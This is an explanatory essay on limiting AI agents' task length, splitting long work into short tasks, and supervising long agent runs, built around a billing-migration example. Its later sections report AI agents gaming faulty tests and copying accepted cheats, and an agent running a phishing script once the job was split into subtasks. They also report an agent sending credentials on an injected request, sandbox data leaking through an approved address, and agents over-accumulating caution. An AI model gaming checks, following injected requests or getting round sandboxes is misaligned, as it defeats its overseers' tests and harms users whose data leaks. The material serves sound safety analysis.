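A one-hour cap would rarely interrupt a normal forty-minute run, so it would mainly protect against runs that go badly wrong. The cap wouldn't stop the agent from misreading the negative amounts, and a memory rule could make that mistake more likely if the approved note left out the 2019 change. Neither limit replaces an engineer's check before the conversion.

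## Working out what a limit costs

A one-hour limit on run time would hardly affect the forty-minute migration, but a one-hour limit on human time would rule it out. To work out how much time it would lose to such a limit, the firm first finds how much of its work is in jobs longer than the limit. Of those, it counts only the jobs an agent would do well enough to be worth delegating, and adds up the time the agent would have saved on them.

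### How work divides by length

Long jobs are often a small share of all jobs but a large share of the hours. Suppose a team does nine half-hour jobs and one ten-hour job. Only one job in ten is longer than an hour, but it takes 69% of the team's time.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measures this for two sets of software and research tasks. The first is the 96 tasks in METR's collection that take at least a minute and that people completed under timed conditions. The second is 246 real issues (faults to repair or features to add) from a METR study of 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025.

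| | METR's timed tasks | Developers' issues |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 24 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| Share of tasks longer than one hour | 28% | 60% |
| Share of tasks longer than four hours | 16% | 9% |
| Share of hours in tasks longer than four hours | 74% | 32% |
| Share of hours in tasks longer than eight hours | 37% | 10% |

Neither set is a representative sample of the work firms do. METR asked the developers for issues they expected to take at most two hours, which excluded most of the long ones. Tadepalli also left out the METR tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, including most of those longer than eight hours.

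A broader set, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks also reported how long they take. The median is four hours, a quarter of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 605 hours. These figures imply that the longest quarter accounts for at least 40% of the total hours. Office work may therefore contain more long tasks than either software set suggests.

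The firm would do better to use actual times from its own records instead of forecasts. The developers in METR's study forecast that no issue would take more than six hours, but the longest took ten. An eight-hour limit applied to their forecasts would have blocked no issues, although a tenth of their time went into issues that took more than eight hours.

### Which long jobs are worth delegating

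An agent that fails can cost more time than it saves. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the costs a company faces if it builds software with agents instead of buying it. Besides writing the software, the company has to check it, move its data across, maintain it and bear the expected cost of failure. A simpler version works for a single job:

saving = p × t − s − (1 − p) × f

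Here t is the number of hours the job would take a person, and p is the agent's chance of success. People spend s hours writing instructions and checking the result, and another f hours cleaning up if the agent fails. After a failure, an engineer still has to do the job by hand, so the firm saves the t hours only when the agent succeeds.

The formula leaves out the agent's fee, which is small in this case. In October the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at public prices, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is roughly $50 an hour of run time, or $35 for a forty-minute migration.

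Suppose instructions and checking take a fifth of the job's human time, and cleaning up after a failure takes another fifth. Delegation then saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. With a 58% chance of success, delegating the migration saves about 2.4 hours on average. At the more cautious estimate of 30%, it loses about 20 minutes, so a limit that ruled it out would save the firm that time.

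The threshold also depends on the damage a failure would do. If wrong invoices reached customers and took eight hours to fix, the agent would need a 60% chance of success to be worth using. Even the optimistic forecast for the migration is just below that.

### The loss under one-hour and eight-hour limits

The firm calculates the cost of a limit by adding up the savings on all the jobs it would block, leaving out any job with a negative saving. Tadepalli doesn't report the share of hours in tasks shorter than an hour, but the published counts and quartiles imply that it is between 5% and 20% for both sets. The table below uses assumed shares of 12% for METR's tasks and 13% for the developers' issues. It counts jobs of one to four hours as two hours, jobs of four to eight as six, and longer ones as ten. Instructions, checking and cleaning up take the same shares of time as before.

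The first column of losses uses METR's curve for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The last column uses a curve through the success rates that OpenAI reported for its own research work in October. Each loss is a share of all the hours of work in the set.

| Set of work | Limit | Loss at benchmark success rates | Loss at OpenAI's success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 1 hour | 30% | 3% |
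| METR's timed tasks | 8 hours | 9% | 0% |
| Developers' issues | 1 hour | 42% | 12% |
| Developers' issues | 8 hours | 2% | 0% |

A one-hour limit rules out more of the work an agent could complete on the developers' issues than on METR's set, even though METR's set has much more very long work. More than half of the developers' hours go into jobs of one to four hours, which an agent usually completes. The loss from a strict limit depends mainly on these medium-length jobs.

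At OpenAI's success rates, a firm loses nothing by limiting tasks to eight hours, because the agent would complete only about 27% of ten-hour jobs. A firm also loses almost nothing from a limit if it insists on a standard that agents don't reach. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. Epoch would lose no finished work of that quality by keeping such tasks from agents, though it might lose some useful drafts.

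The zeros in the table may still be too low, because an agent with a low average success rate on long jobs might do some of them reliably. If the firm could tell in advance which 27% of ten-hour jobs its agent can do, it could delegate only those. An eight-hour limit would then prevent it from delegating about 8% of all hours in METR's set and 2% in the developers'.

### How growth raises the cost of a fixed limit

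A fixed limit on task length may soon become strict, even if it is generous now, because agents' horizons are growing. If an agent's horizon doubles every d months, a limit set equal to its original horizon is 2^(−t/d) times its new horizon after t months. After a year, the limit is about 10% of the new horizon with the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, and about 30% with a seven-month doubling time.

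The loss grows more slowly than the horizon, because it can't exceed the work the limit blocks. On the benchmark curve, a year of fast growth raises the loss under an eight-hour limit from 9% to 24% of hours on METR's tasks, and from 2% to 7% on the developers' issues. The loss under a one-hour limit rises to more than 60% on both. These figures assume the firm's work stays the same. If the firm started giving agents larger projects, the loss would be greater.

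Most of the increase could come early. Tadepalli estimates that above four hours, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31). If we assume that an agent can do all tasks shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, each doubling of the horizon lets it do about 60% of the remaining work. After one doubling, agents could therefore do about 60% of the work blocked by a limit set at today's horizon, and after two, about 84%.

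More exactly, those percentages are shares of all the work that now lies beyond the limit. They are uncertain, since the longest task in the data took 18.5 hours and Tadepalli's range for the exponent implies anything from 30% to 73% per doubling.

The firm could instead set the limit at two thirds of the current horizon and update it as agents improve. After a year of fast growth, an eight-hour limit would become an 80-hour one. This would keep the cost down, but an engineer would have ten times as much work to review after each run.

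### Costs that hours don't show

The firm may recover some of the loss by splitting a long job into pieces that the limit allows, but every handover between pieces takes an engineer's attention and may lose some context. An agent that finishes an eight-hour job in forty minutes would finish a one-hour piece every five. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that in mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. At the migration's pace, a person with four agents would have a finished piece to check every 75 seconds, and a person with 16 would have one every 19 seconds.

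A blocked job can also delay other people's work. If the firm's new invoicing system depends on the migration, the delay may cost the firm more than a day of an engineer's time would.

A firm that judged a limit only by records of past work, such as last year's engineering hours, would leave out jobs that nobody would have started without agents. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software at least once because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money this saved or whether the replacements worked well.

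### The argument from competition

The cost discussed so far falls on the firm that adopts the limit. A developer that limits the agents it sells may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that this kind of pressure would undermine attempts to restrict AI to giving advice. Such "tool AIs" answer questions and leave people to act, as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

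Gwern argues on economic grounds that people become the slowest step as software improves. If human decisions take up half the time a trading system needs, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. In the migration, people spend about 96 minutes on instructions and checking, and the agent works for 40. Even an infinitely fast agent would shorten the job by less than a third, so the firm would have a strong incentive to cut the checking.

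The essay also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how much computation to spend on a problem. It can also limit itself to giving advice, so it can do anything a tool can do.

The economic argument also applies to task length, because a developer without a limit can offer agents for every short task that a limited rival covers, and for long tasks too. The argument about intelligence is weaker here, because an agent restricted to one-hour tasks can still choose its data and run experiments, though it can't follow a line of experiments for a week.

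Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." The essay also makes an exception for agents that perform considerably worse than tools. If long runs often went badly wrong, customers would want a limit for their own benefit.

People often extend the argument to say that a careful developer's limit would make the world less safe by moving work to careless developers. The effect depends on how much work moves and how much riskier the rivals are. If a share d of the blocked work moves to rivals that run r times the risk on it, the total risk from that work becomes d × r times what it was. If half the work moves and the rivals are three times as risky, the risk rises by 50%. If only a fifth moves, the risk falls by 40%. Without good estimates of d and r, the argument doesn't show whether a developer should limit its agents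 when rivals don't.

Competition is also the main reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone. Under a ban like the one Cohen and colleagues propose, a developer that complied wouldn't lose customers to one that refused. Infobae reports that Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development before METR reported that the company's own progress had sped up. A company can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone without contradicting itself, though Infobae's report doesn't establish that competition was Anthropic's reason for not slowing down.

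*LLMs as a planning overhang* doubts that restrictions on agents would hold, because researchers will build agents anyway. It also suggests that delay could be harmful, because if language models keep getting better at planning while agents are restricted, later agents will have much stronger planners to draw on. A fixed task-length limit could have a similar effect, since lifting it after a year of fast growth would expose people to agents with ten times the horizon they were used to. Supporters of common rules could reply that a limit can rise gradually and that the delay gives people time to prepare.

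None of this matters much to the firm with the billing records, because it bears most of the risk of its own migration and limiting its agent doesn't shift that risk elsewhere.

### Microsoft's cap on Bing chat

Microsoft tried a unilateral limit in 2023, on the length of conversations rather than agents' tasks. The chatbot it launched in its Bing search engine that February had no such limit at first. In one long conversation, described in *Bing Unbound*, the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other.

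Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about their first week, reported that answers could become repetitive or stray from the intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft believed that long sessions made the model lose track of which question it was answering. It also found that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. It also cleared the chatbot's context after every session. Microsoft expected the cap to have little effect on users, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But counting conversations understates the loss, just as counting tasks does. If the other 99% averaged six messages, that 1% would contain at least about 8% of all messages.

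Users soon asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the cap to six turns. Its post *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* said it had acted because of "a handful of cases". The cap reached ten turns in March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and later rose to 15 and 20. It had risen sixfold in 15 weeks by 1 June, when it reached 30, with 300 turns allowed a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

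Microsoft had also worked on the cause of the problem. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* credits the increases partly to a tagging system that helped the chatbot keep track of who had said what. The cap let Microsoft quickly reduce the harm while it looked for a fix. It's hard to tell how much the fix mattered compared with users' complaints, because both were reasons to raise the cap. An agent with access to a billing database can do more damage in five steps than a search chatbot can in five replies, so the case is better evidence about the pressure to relax a limit than about how safe it is to do so.

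### The cost to safety research

A limit on everyone's agents would also restrict researchers who use them to make AI safer. Much of this research now consists of building software and running experiments, which can take days. However, Gwern quotes the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who thought that an advanced AI confined to giving advice could greatly help researchers work out how to make AI safe. If so, safety research might not need long autonomous runs.

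Tadepalli's model of AI research gives a rough idea of how much a limit could slow such work. In the model, research needs many kinds of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The tasks left to people therefore hold back the rest. If agents may do a share α of the work, then even with unlimited computing power research can go at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as it would without agents. The parameter σ describes how well one kind of task can replace another, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. If safety research had the same mix of lengths as METR's timed tasks, a one-hour limit would leave agents 12% of the work and cap the speed-up at about 1.4 times. An eight-hour limit would leave them 63% and allow a speed-up of up to 13 times. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all, the two ceilings would be 1.1 and 2.7.

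These ceilings assume that agents succeed at everything they are allowed to do, and nobody has measured σ directly. The same ceilings would apply to research that makes AI more capable, so a common limit could give safety researchers more time as well as slowing them down. Whether they would gain overall depends on which kind of research relies more on long tasks, and the task-length data don't separate the two.

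Today a limit on task length would mainly reduce the help models give in implementing ideas. OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped implement them, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

Some safety research requires long runs. To find out whether an agent still obeys a safety rule after a week of work, researchers have to let one work for a week. A common rule could allow such runs in isolated test environments with no real customer data and no connection to live systems.

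## Splitting long work into short tasks

A one-hour limit rules out the eight-hour migration only if the migration has to be a single task. The firm could instead have one component plan the work, hand out short pieces to other agents, check the results and join them. Supporters of this design, called decomposition, hope to get the whole job done without any one agent working for long or seeing more than it needs.

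### From AI services to agent teams

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a collection of systems, each performing a bounded service, could provide the same abilities as the single, do-anything superintelligent agent imagined in much early writing about dangerous AI. To design a machine, for example, one component would discuss the client's wishes and a second would turn them into a technical specification. Others would propose, simulate and score designs, and people would choose what to build.

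None of these components has the task of improving itself or steering the world toward a goal. Drexler expects developers to select components that do their tasks efficiently, which should eliminate those that spend effort on anything else. A project as broad as curing cancer could work this way, with separate systems running experiments and comparing proposals while people approve the funding and the clinical trials. No agent would be told to "cure cancer", so none would have that reason to steal resources or kidnap test subjects.

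Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the related idea of breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. In 2018 Ought explained how people could do this. Each person gets one question and about 15 minutes. They can answer it, write notes or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to another person, who sees only what it contains and can ask sub-questions too, so the work forms a tree. A question can point to something too long to copy, such as a book.

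Because each person starts fresh and works only briefly, nobody builds up knowledge or plans that aren't in the record. Any bad result would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Ought thought this was a much better starting point than training a system only on its results, but far from a guarantee.

Later work applied the idea to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), developers had a model answer science questions, starting with the simplest possible division of the task. They compared its answers with correct ones, traced each failure to a step, divided or changed that step, and repeated the process. People still had to design most of the divisions, which helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts.

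In many of today's agent teams, a model divides the work. In one system that Wang and colleagues studied, an orchestrator directs four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. In another, a manager assembles a group of specialists for each question. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler judged that the services model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what he anticipated in the original work.

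A team of agents can fail before its workers begin. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error arose while the team was setting up the task, and in another 24 it arose while an agent was choosing a plan, an action or a delegate. If the orchestrator gives a worker the wrong assignment, the job will fail even if the worker completes that assignment perfectly.

### A million steps without an error

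In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested extreme decomposition on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In 2025, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

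They gave every move to a fresh agent, which received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returned its move and the new position, and both went to the next agent. *LEAD* (2026) calls this arrangement atomic decomposition and explains that discarding the history stops errors from building up in the context. But if an agent returns a wrong position, the next agent starts from it and has no history that might reveal the mistake.

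Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several copies of the model vote on each move. They kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where p is the chance that one vote is right and k is the required lead. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, a single vote per move gives practically no chance of completing a million moves. A lead of two gives about 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

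The formula assumes that votes are independent. To make shared mistakes less likely, the researchers threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers often meant the model had become confused. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones. With these rules, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Some moves were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

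The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. A short description of the disks contains everything the next agent needs. Each step has one correct answer, so votes are easy to compare. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting would grow exponentially with the number of moves given to each agent, because copies rarely agree exactly on a long sequence.

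A program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle. The researchers respond that they wanted to test whether models could carry out a very long task, and the experiment shows that a small error rate per step need not prevent this. It provides little evidence about jobs where the hard part is working out the steps. A preliminary version in which agents also divided up the task gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication, like the puzzle, has exact answers.

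Voting would not solve the main problem in the billing migration. Suppose ten copies of an agent vote on what a negative amount from 2021 means. If nothing they can read mentions that the meaning changed in 2019, they may all wrongly call it a refund.

### What splitting does for the migration

If the agent's risk of failing stays the same from hour to hour, the migration has a 63% chance of success whether the agent does it in one run or in eight unchecked one-hour pieces.

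Now suppose an engineer reviews each piece and catches 80% of the faulty ones, and the agent redoes those until they pass. Only a fifth of the original risk gets through, and the chance of success rises to about 91%. Cutting the job into 64 pieces of seven and a half minutes still gives 91%. Each piece is an eighth as risky, but there are eight times as many of them. For small pieces, the result is close to

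S^(1 − c)

where S is the chance of success without review and c is the share of faulty pieces that review catches. The number of pieces doesn't appear in the formula.

| How the firm divides the job | Share of faulty pieces caught | Chance of success | Pieces to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | No review | 63% | 0 |
| One run | 80% | 89% | 1 |
| 8 pieces | No review | 63% | 0 |
| 8 pieces | 80% | 91% | 8 |
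| 64 pieces | 80% | 91% | 64 |
| 64 pieces | 95% | 98% | 64 |
| 64 pieces | 60% | 83% | 64 |

Almost all of the gain comes from checking. If the engineer could spot 80% of faulty migrations from the finished database, reviewing it once would do nearly as well as reviewing eight pieces. That is unlikely, since a wrong conversion rule is much easier to see in the piece that introduced it. Smaller pieces also reduce rework. The agent would redo about 5% of the job with eight pieces, compared with about 42% if it had to repeat the whole migration after every failed review.

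Splitting the work into shorter tasks improves the result only if it makes faults easier to catch. It could make them harder to catch, because a reviewer who sees seven minutes of work may not be able to tell what it is for. More tasks also take longer to review. At five minutes each, eight reviews take 40 minutes, while 64 take five hours and 20 minutes, which is most of the working day the firm hoped to save.

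Handovers add a risk that the table leaves out. If each handover had a 1% chance of losing something essential, and no review caught the loss, the success rate would fall from 91% to 85% with eight pieces and to 48% with 64. The table also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but agents often fail the same task repeatedly. The engineer should therefore explain what was wrong before the agent tries again.

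### Whether a system of short tasks is safer

Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting up work should make AI safer as well as more reliable. An agent with one tiny task needs little information and few permissions, which makes it easier to contain and audit. Separate agents have less opportunity to work together on something harmful. Small models can also do most of the work, so developers would rely less on powerful models that might be dangerous.

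Carlsmith makes the related argument that a person can reach a distant goal with help from an AI that has no distant goal. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for a plan, then for the next step as circumstances change. The AI pursues only the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars.

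This works because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. When the person misjudges a plan, the likely result is one that looks good but doesn't work, which Carlsmith considers less frightening than a plan designed to help an AI take over. He thinks short-term systems could do a lot of useful safety research this way, such as finding bugs in code and running short experiments.

The argument assumes that the AI isn't powerful enough to seize control of its own reward. Carlsmith also lists reasons for doubt. People may be unable to judge the steps that matter most, and developers may not know how to build a system with only short-term goals. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Systems that pursue long-term goals directly might also perform better and outcompete short-term ones.

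In a team of agents, the third problem could arise by accident. The workers may each have a ten-minute task, but the orchestrator follows the whole job, remembers the results and chooses what happens next. If it is told to cut billing costs over five years, the team could act like a single agent with a five-year aim, even though every worker stops after ten minutes. Drexler acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study.

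Dividing a job can also hide its purpose from the agents that do it. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to run a script from a phishing email when it had the user's original instruction, but ran it when the same job arrived as subtasks. A reviewer who sees only one piece has the same problem. For example, several migration steps could each pass review but together let a contractor read customer records. Someone therefore has to review the plan and the combined result as well as the pieces.

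### Cheating that spreads between agents

Drexler thought that AI systems would collude to deceive people only under "peculiar and fragile preconditions". But *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that agents can influence one another without any agreement between them.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, and the harness labelled any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated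 too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no examples to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

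Catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejected cheat still shows them how. This is a serious problem for the splitting calculation, which assumes that a rejected piece does no further harm.

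Warnings worked better when they came early. When a teammate warned in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the harness had already accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, the number of cheats among 80 agents fell from 61 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

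One result favours short sessions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so ending the session and passing on little information removed most of the accepted cheat's influence.

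The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold everywhere, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5. Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but they don't show how often it starts in ordinary work.

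The same thing could happen in the migration if the firm's check on totals were wrong, perhaps because the old database rounded some amounts differently. An agent might alter a few invoices to make the totals match, and the other agents would then find its method in the shared log, marked as passed. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The firm could also keep rejected work out of the shared log, though Vaid did not test whether this helps.

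Meyerson's agents avoided this danger because they had no shared log. Each saw only the strategy, the position and the previous move. Few real jobs allow agents to be this isolated, because they need to know what the others have done so that their work fits together. Sharing more context makes it easier for one agent's mistake or cheating to spread to the rest.

### Work that resists splitting

Some work divides easily because a person can do a small part correctly without understanding the rest. *Break It Down* tested this kind of work by having people do arithmetic, sorting and transcription either as large tasks or as sets of tiny ones. The tiny tasks took longer overall but produced better results.

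Programming proved harder in an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each participant worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Progress was easier when an earlier participant had defined a self-contained piece, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

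One of the people behind the experiment thought it was too small and uncertain to show how well such work can be divided, since the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Agents also read much faster than people, so ten pages would delay them less. But they still depend on the previous worker to write down what they need to know, and the participant found that fixing a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

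Ought expected particular trouble with problems that people solve by learning concepts over a long time. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve a hard exercise because they have worked through the easier ones before it. If strangers took turns on the exercise for 15 minutes each, they would need someone to write all of that understanding down. Ought points out that a tree of short tasks can in principle carry out any algorithm, so the obstacle is finding the right algorithm through short tasks alone.

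Open-ended research has a similar difficulty, because each result can change what is worth doing next, so a planner can't assign all the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no workable division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

The migration contains both kinds of work. Converting the tables divides well once the rules are clear, but working out the rules doesn't, because the change in negative amounts may be noticeable only to someone who compares invoices from different years with refunds and customer complaints. The firm should give that part to one agent or engineer as a single task and have someone who knows the records approve the written rules. Other agents can then convert the tables in short pieces, and an engineer can check a sample of each piece against the rules before anyone combines the pieces.

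## Supervising agents that work for hours or days

Some parts of a long job, such as working out what the old billing records mean, are hard to divide. The firm could instead let one agent work for as long as the job takes and limit the harm its mistakes can do. Developers already run agents for days. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run) over nearly 2,000 sessions, with no active human intervention. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a prototype operating system.

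Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes in more detail the safeguards on another long run, in which a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers, into a form that a computer can check. The run took 28.7 hours, and no researcher steered the agents.

### Writing the task and its stopping conditions

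An agent on a long run needs to know what counts as finished and when to give up. In the Fermat run, the team had a list of 60 statements to prove and a program graded each proof, so there was little doubt about what remained. The firm could define the migration as finished when every table has loaded, the totals agree, and an engineer has compared 50 converted invoices from before and after 2019 with the originals.

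Agents can stop too early as well as too late. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes stops partway through a long task and lists the remaining work, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. The guide suggests telling the model to be persistent. In the Fermat run, the harness sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

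But the firm should set limits when it asks for persistence, because persistence on a seemingly impossible task contributed to OpenAI's security incident in July. The firm could tell the agent to work through timeouts and failed commands, but to stop if the totals still disagree after three attempts, if the meaning of a field is unclear, or if the job needs access it doesn't have. A hard cap on run time would stop the agent in cases nobody foresaw. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, and their AI annotator judged that a rule for ending stalled runs could have caught 40% of them.

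The agent should also write a plan and wait for an engineer to approve it. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, a Japanese news article, reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Most single actions are harmless, so the difference doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. But fatal mistakes often start in the plan, where they are easy to fix. An engineer who read "convert all negative amounts to refunds" in a plan could correct it in one sentence.

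### Granting the least access

The firm can limit what the agent can do as well as monitor it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends such limits because any monitor that relies on judgment will sometimes miss a harmful action. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. Each agent in the Fermat run had its own sandbox with no internet access, and could reach the team's shared files and database only through a gateway.

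In one of Anthropic's internal security exercises, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor that looks for actions the user didn't ask for had little to detect, because the request came from the user. Denying the agent access to the credentials would have prevented the leak even if the agent followed the request and the monitor missed it.

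A sandbox also saves people's attention. When Anthropic let Claude Code write freely inside its workspace but blocked network access by default, requests for permission fell by 84%.

However, a sandbox may not restrict as much as its owner thinks. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that files could leave one of its sandboxes through an approved address, because that address also accepted uploads to other people's accounts. GitLab warns that if the computer lacks the right permissions, jobs on its agent platform can run without their sandbox, with only a warning in the log, though administrators can now make such jobs fail instead. The firm should test the agent's limits before the run, for example by using the agent's account to try to delete a dummy record.

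The migration agent needs a read-only copy of the old database and permission to write to a new database that no live system uses yet. It doesn't need access to the program that sends invoices.

### Keeping safety rules outside the conversation

The SCARBench experiments showed that agents sometimes overlook a safety rule from many turns earlier. Shen and colleagues designed a defence called STAR-Guard, which stores such rules outside the conversation. When a user states a rule, a language model records what kind of work it covers, what triggers it and what it requires. In the inbox example, the rule would cover email, be triggered by deletion and require the user's approval. When a later request matches a stored rule, the harness adds the rule to that request.

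A second layer, which follows fixed rules rather than a model's judgment, then checks each proposed action against the active rules before the action takes effect. It can block the action or first carry out a missing step, such as asking for approval.

With STAR-Guard, the rate at which GPT-5.5 overlooked a rule fell from 11.5% to zero. This is a good result, but the same researchers designed the test, and the defence still fails if the model records a rule wrongly or doesn't recognise that it applies. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the second layer can stop an agent from completing some tasks, so they activate it only after the first layer has found a relevant rule.

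The migration needs only a few rules, so an engineer could write them by hand in a file and have the harness add them to the agent's context whenever it resumes. The agent should be able to read this file but not edit it. Anthropic warns that if a malicious instruction gets into an agent's saved notes, the agent will load it again at every start.

The firm should also remove rules it no longer needs. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 describes caution "piling up" until agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. If a rule changes during a run, the guide advises putting the new version in the latest message rather than editing an earlier one, which can make the request fail. The agent may still keep pursuing its old goal, as Menon and colleagues found.

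### Saving progress so that work can be undone

A checkpoint should cover everything the agent may have changed, so the firm should save the new database, the agent's notes and the conversion rules together. After restoring them, the firm should correct the faulty rule before restarting the agent.

Actions that reach other systems are harder to undo. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat an action it has already taken, including a payment. Ordinary software avoids this by labelling each request and ignoring duplicates. An agent rewrites its request each time, so the repeat may differ enough to be treated as new. The harness should keep a list of the messages and payments the agent has sent and show it to the restored agent.

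Saved progress also helps agents continue each other's work. In Anthropic's early attempts at the Fermat proof, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. In the later run, they used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent also had its own copy of the files and submitted changes to a common version, so a bad change didn't immediately affect all the agents.

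### How often to review

Frequent reviews take an engineer's time, but rare ones let more work build on a mistake. There is a similar tradeoff in fault-tolerant computing, which has a standard rule for how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes.

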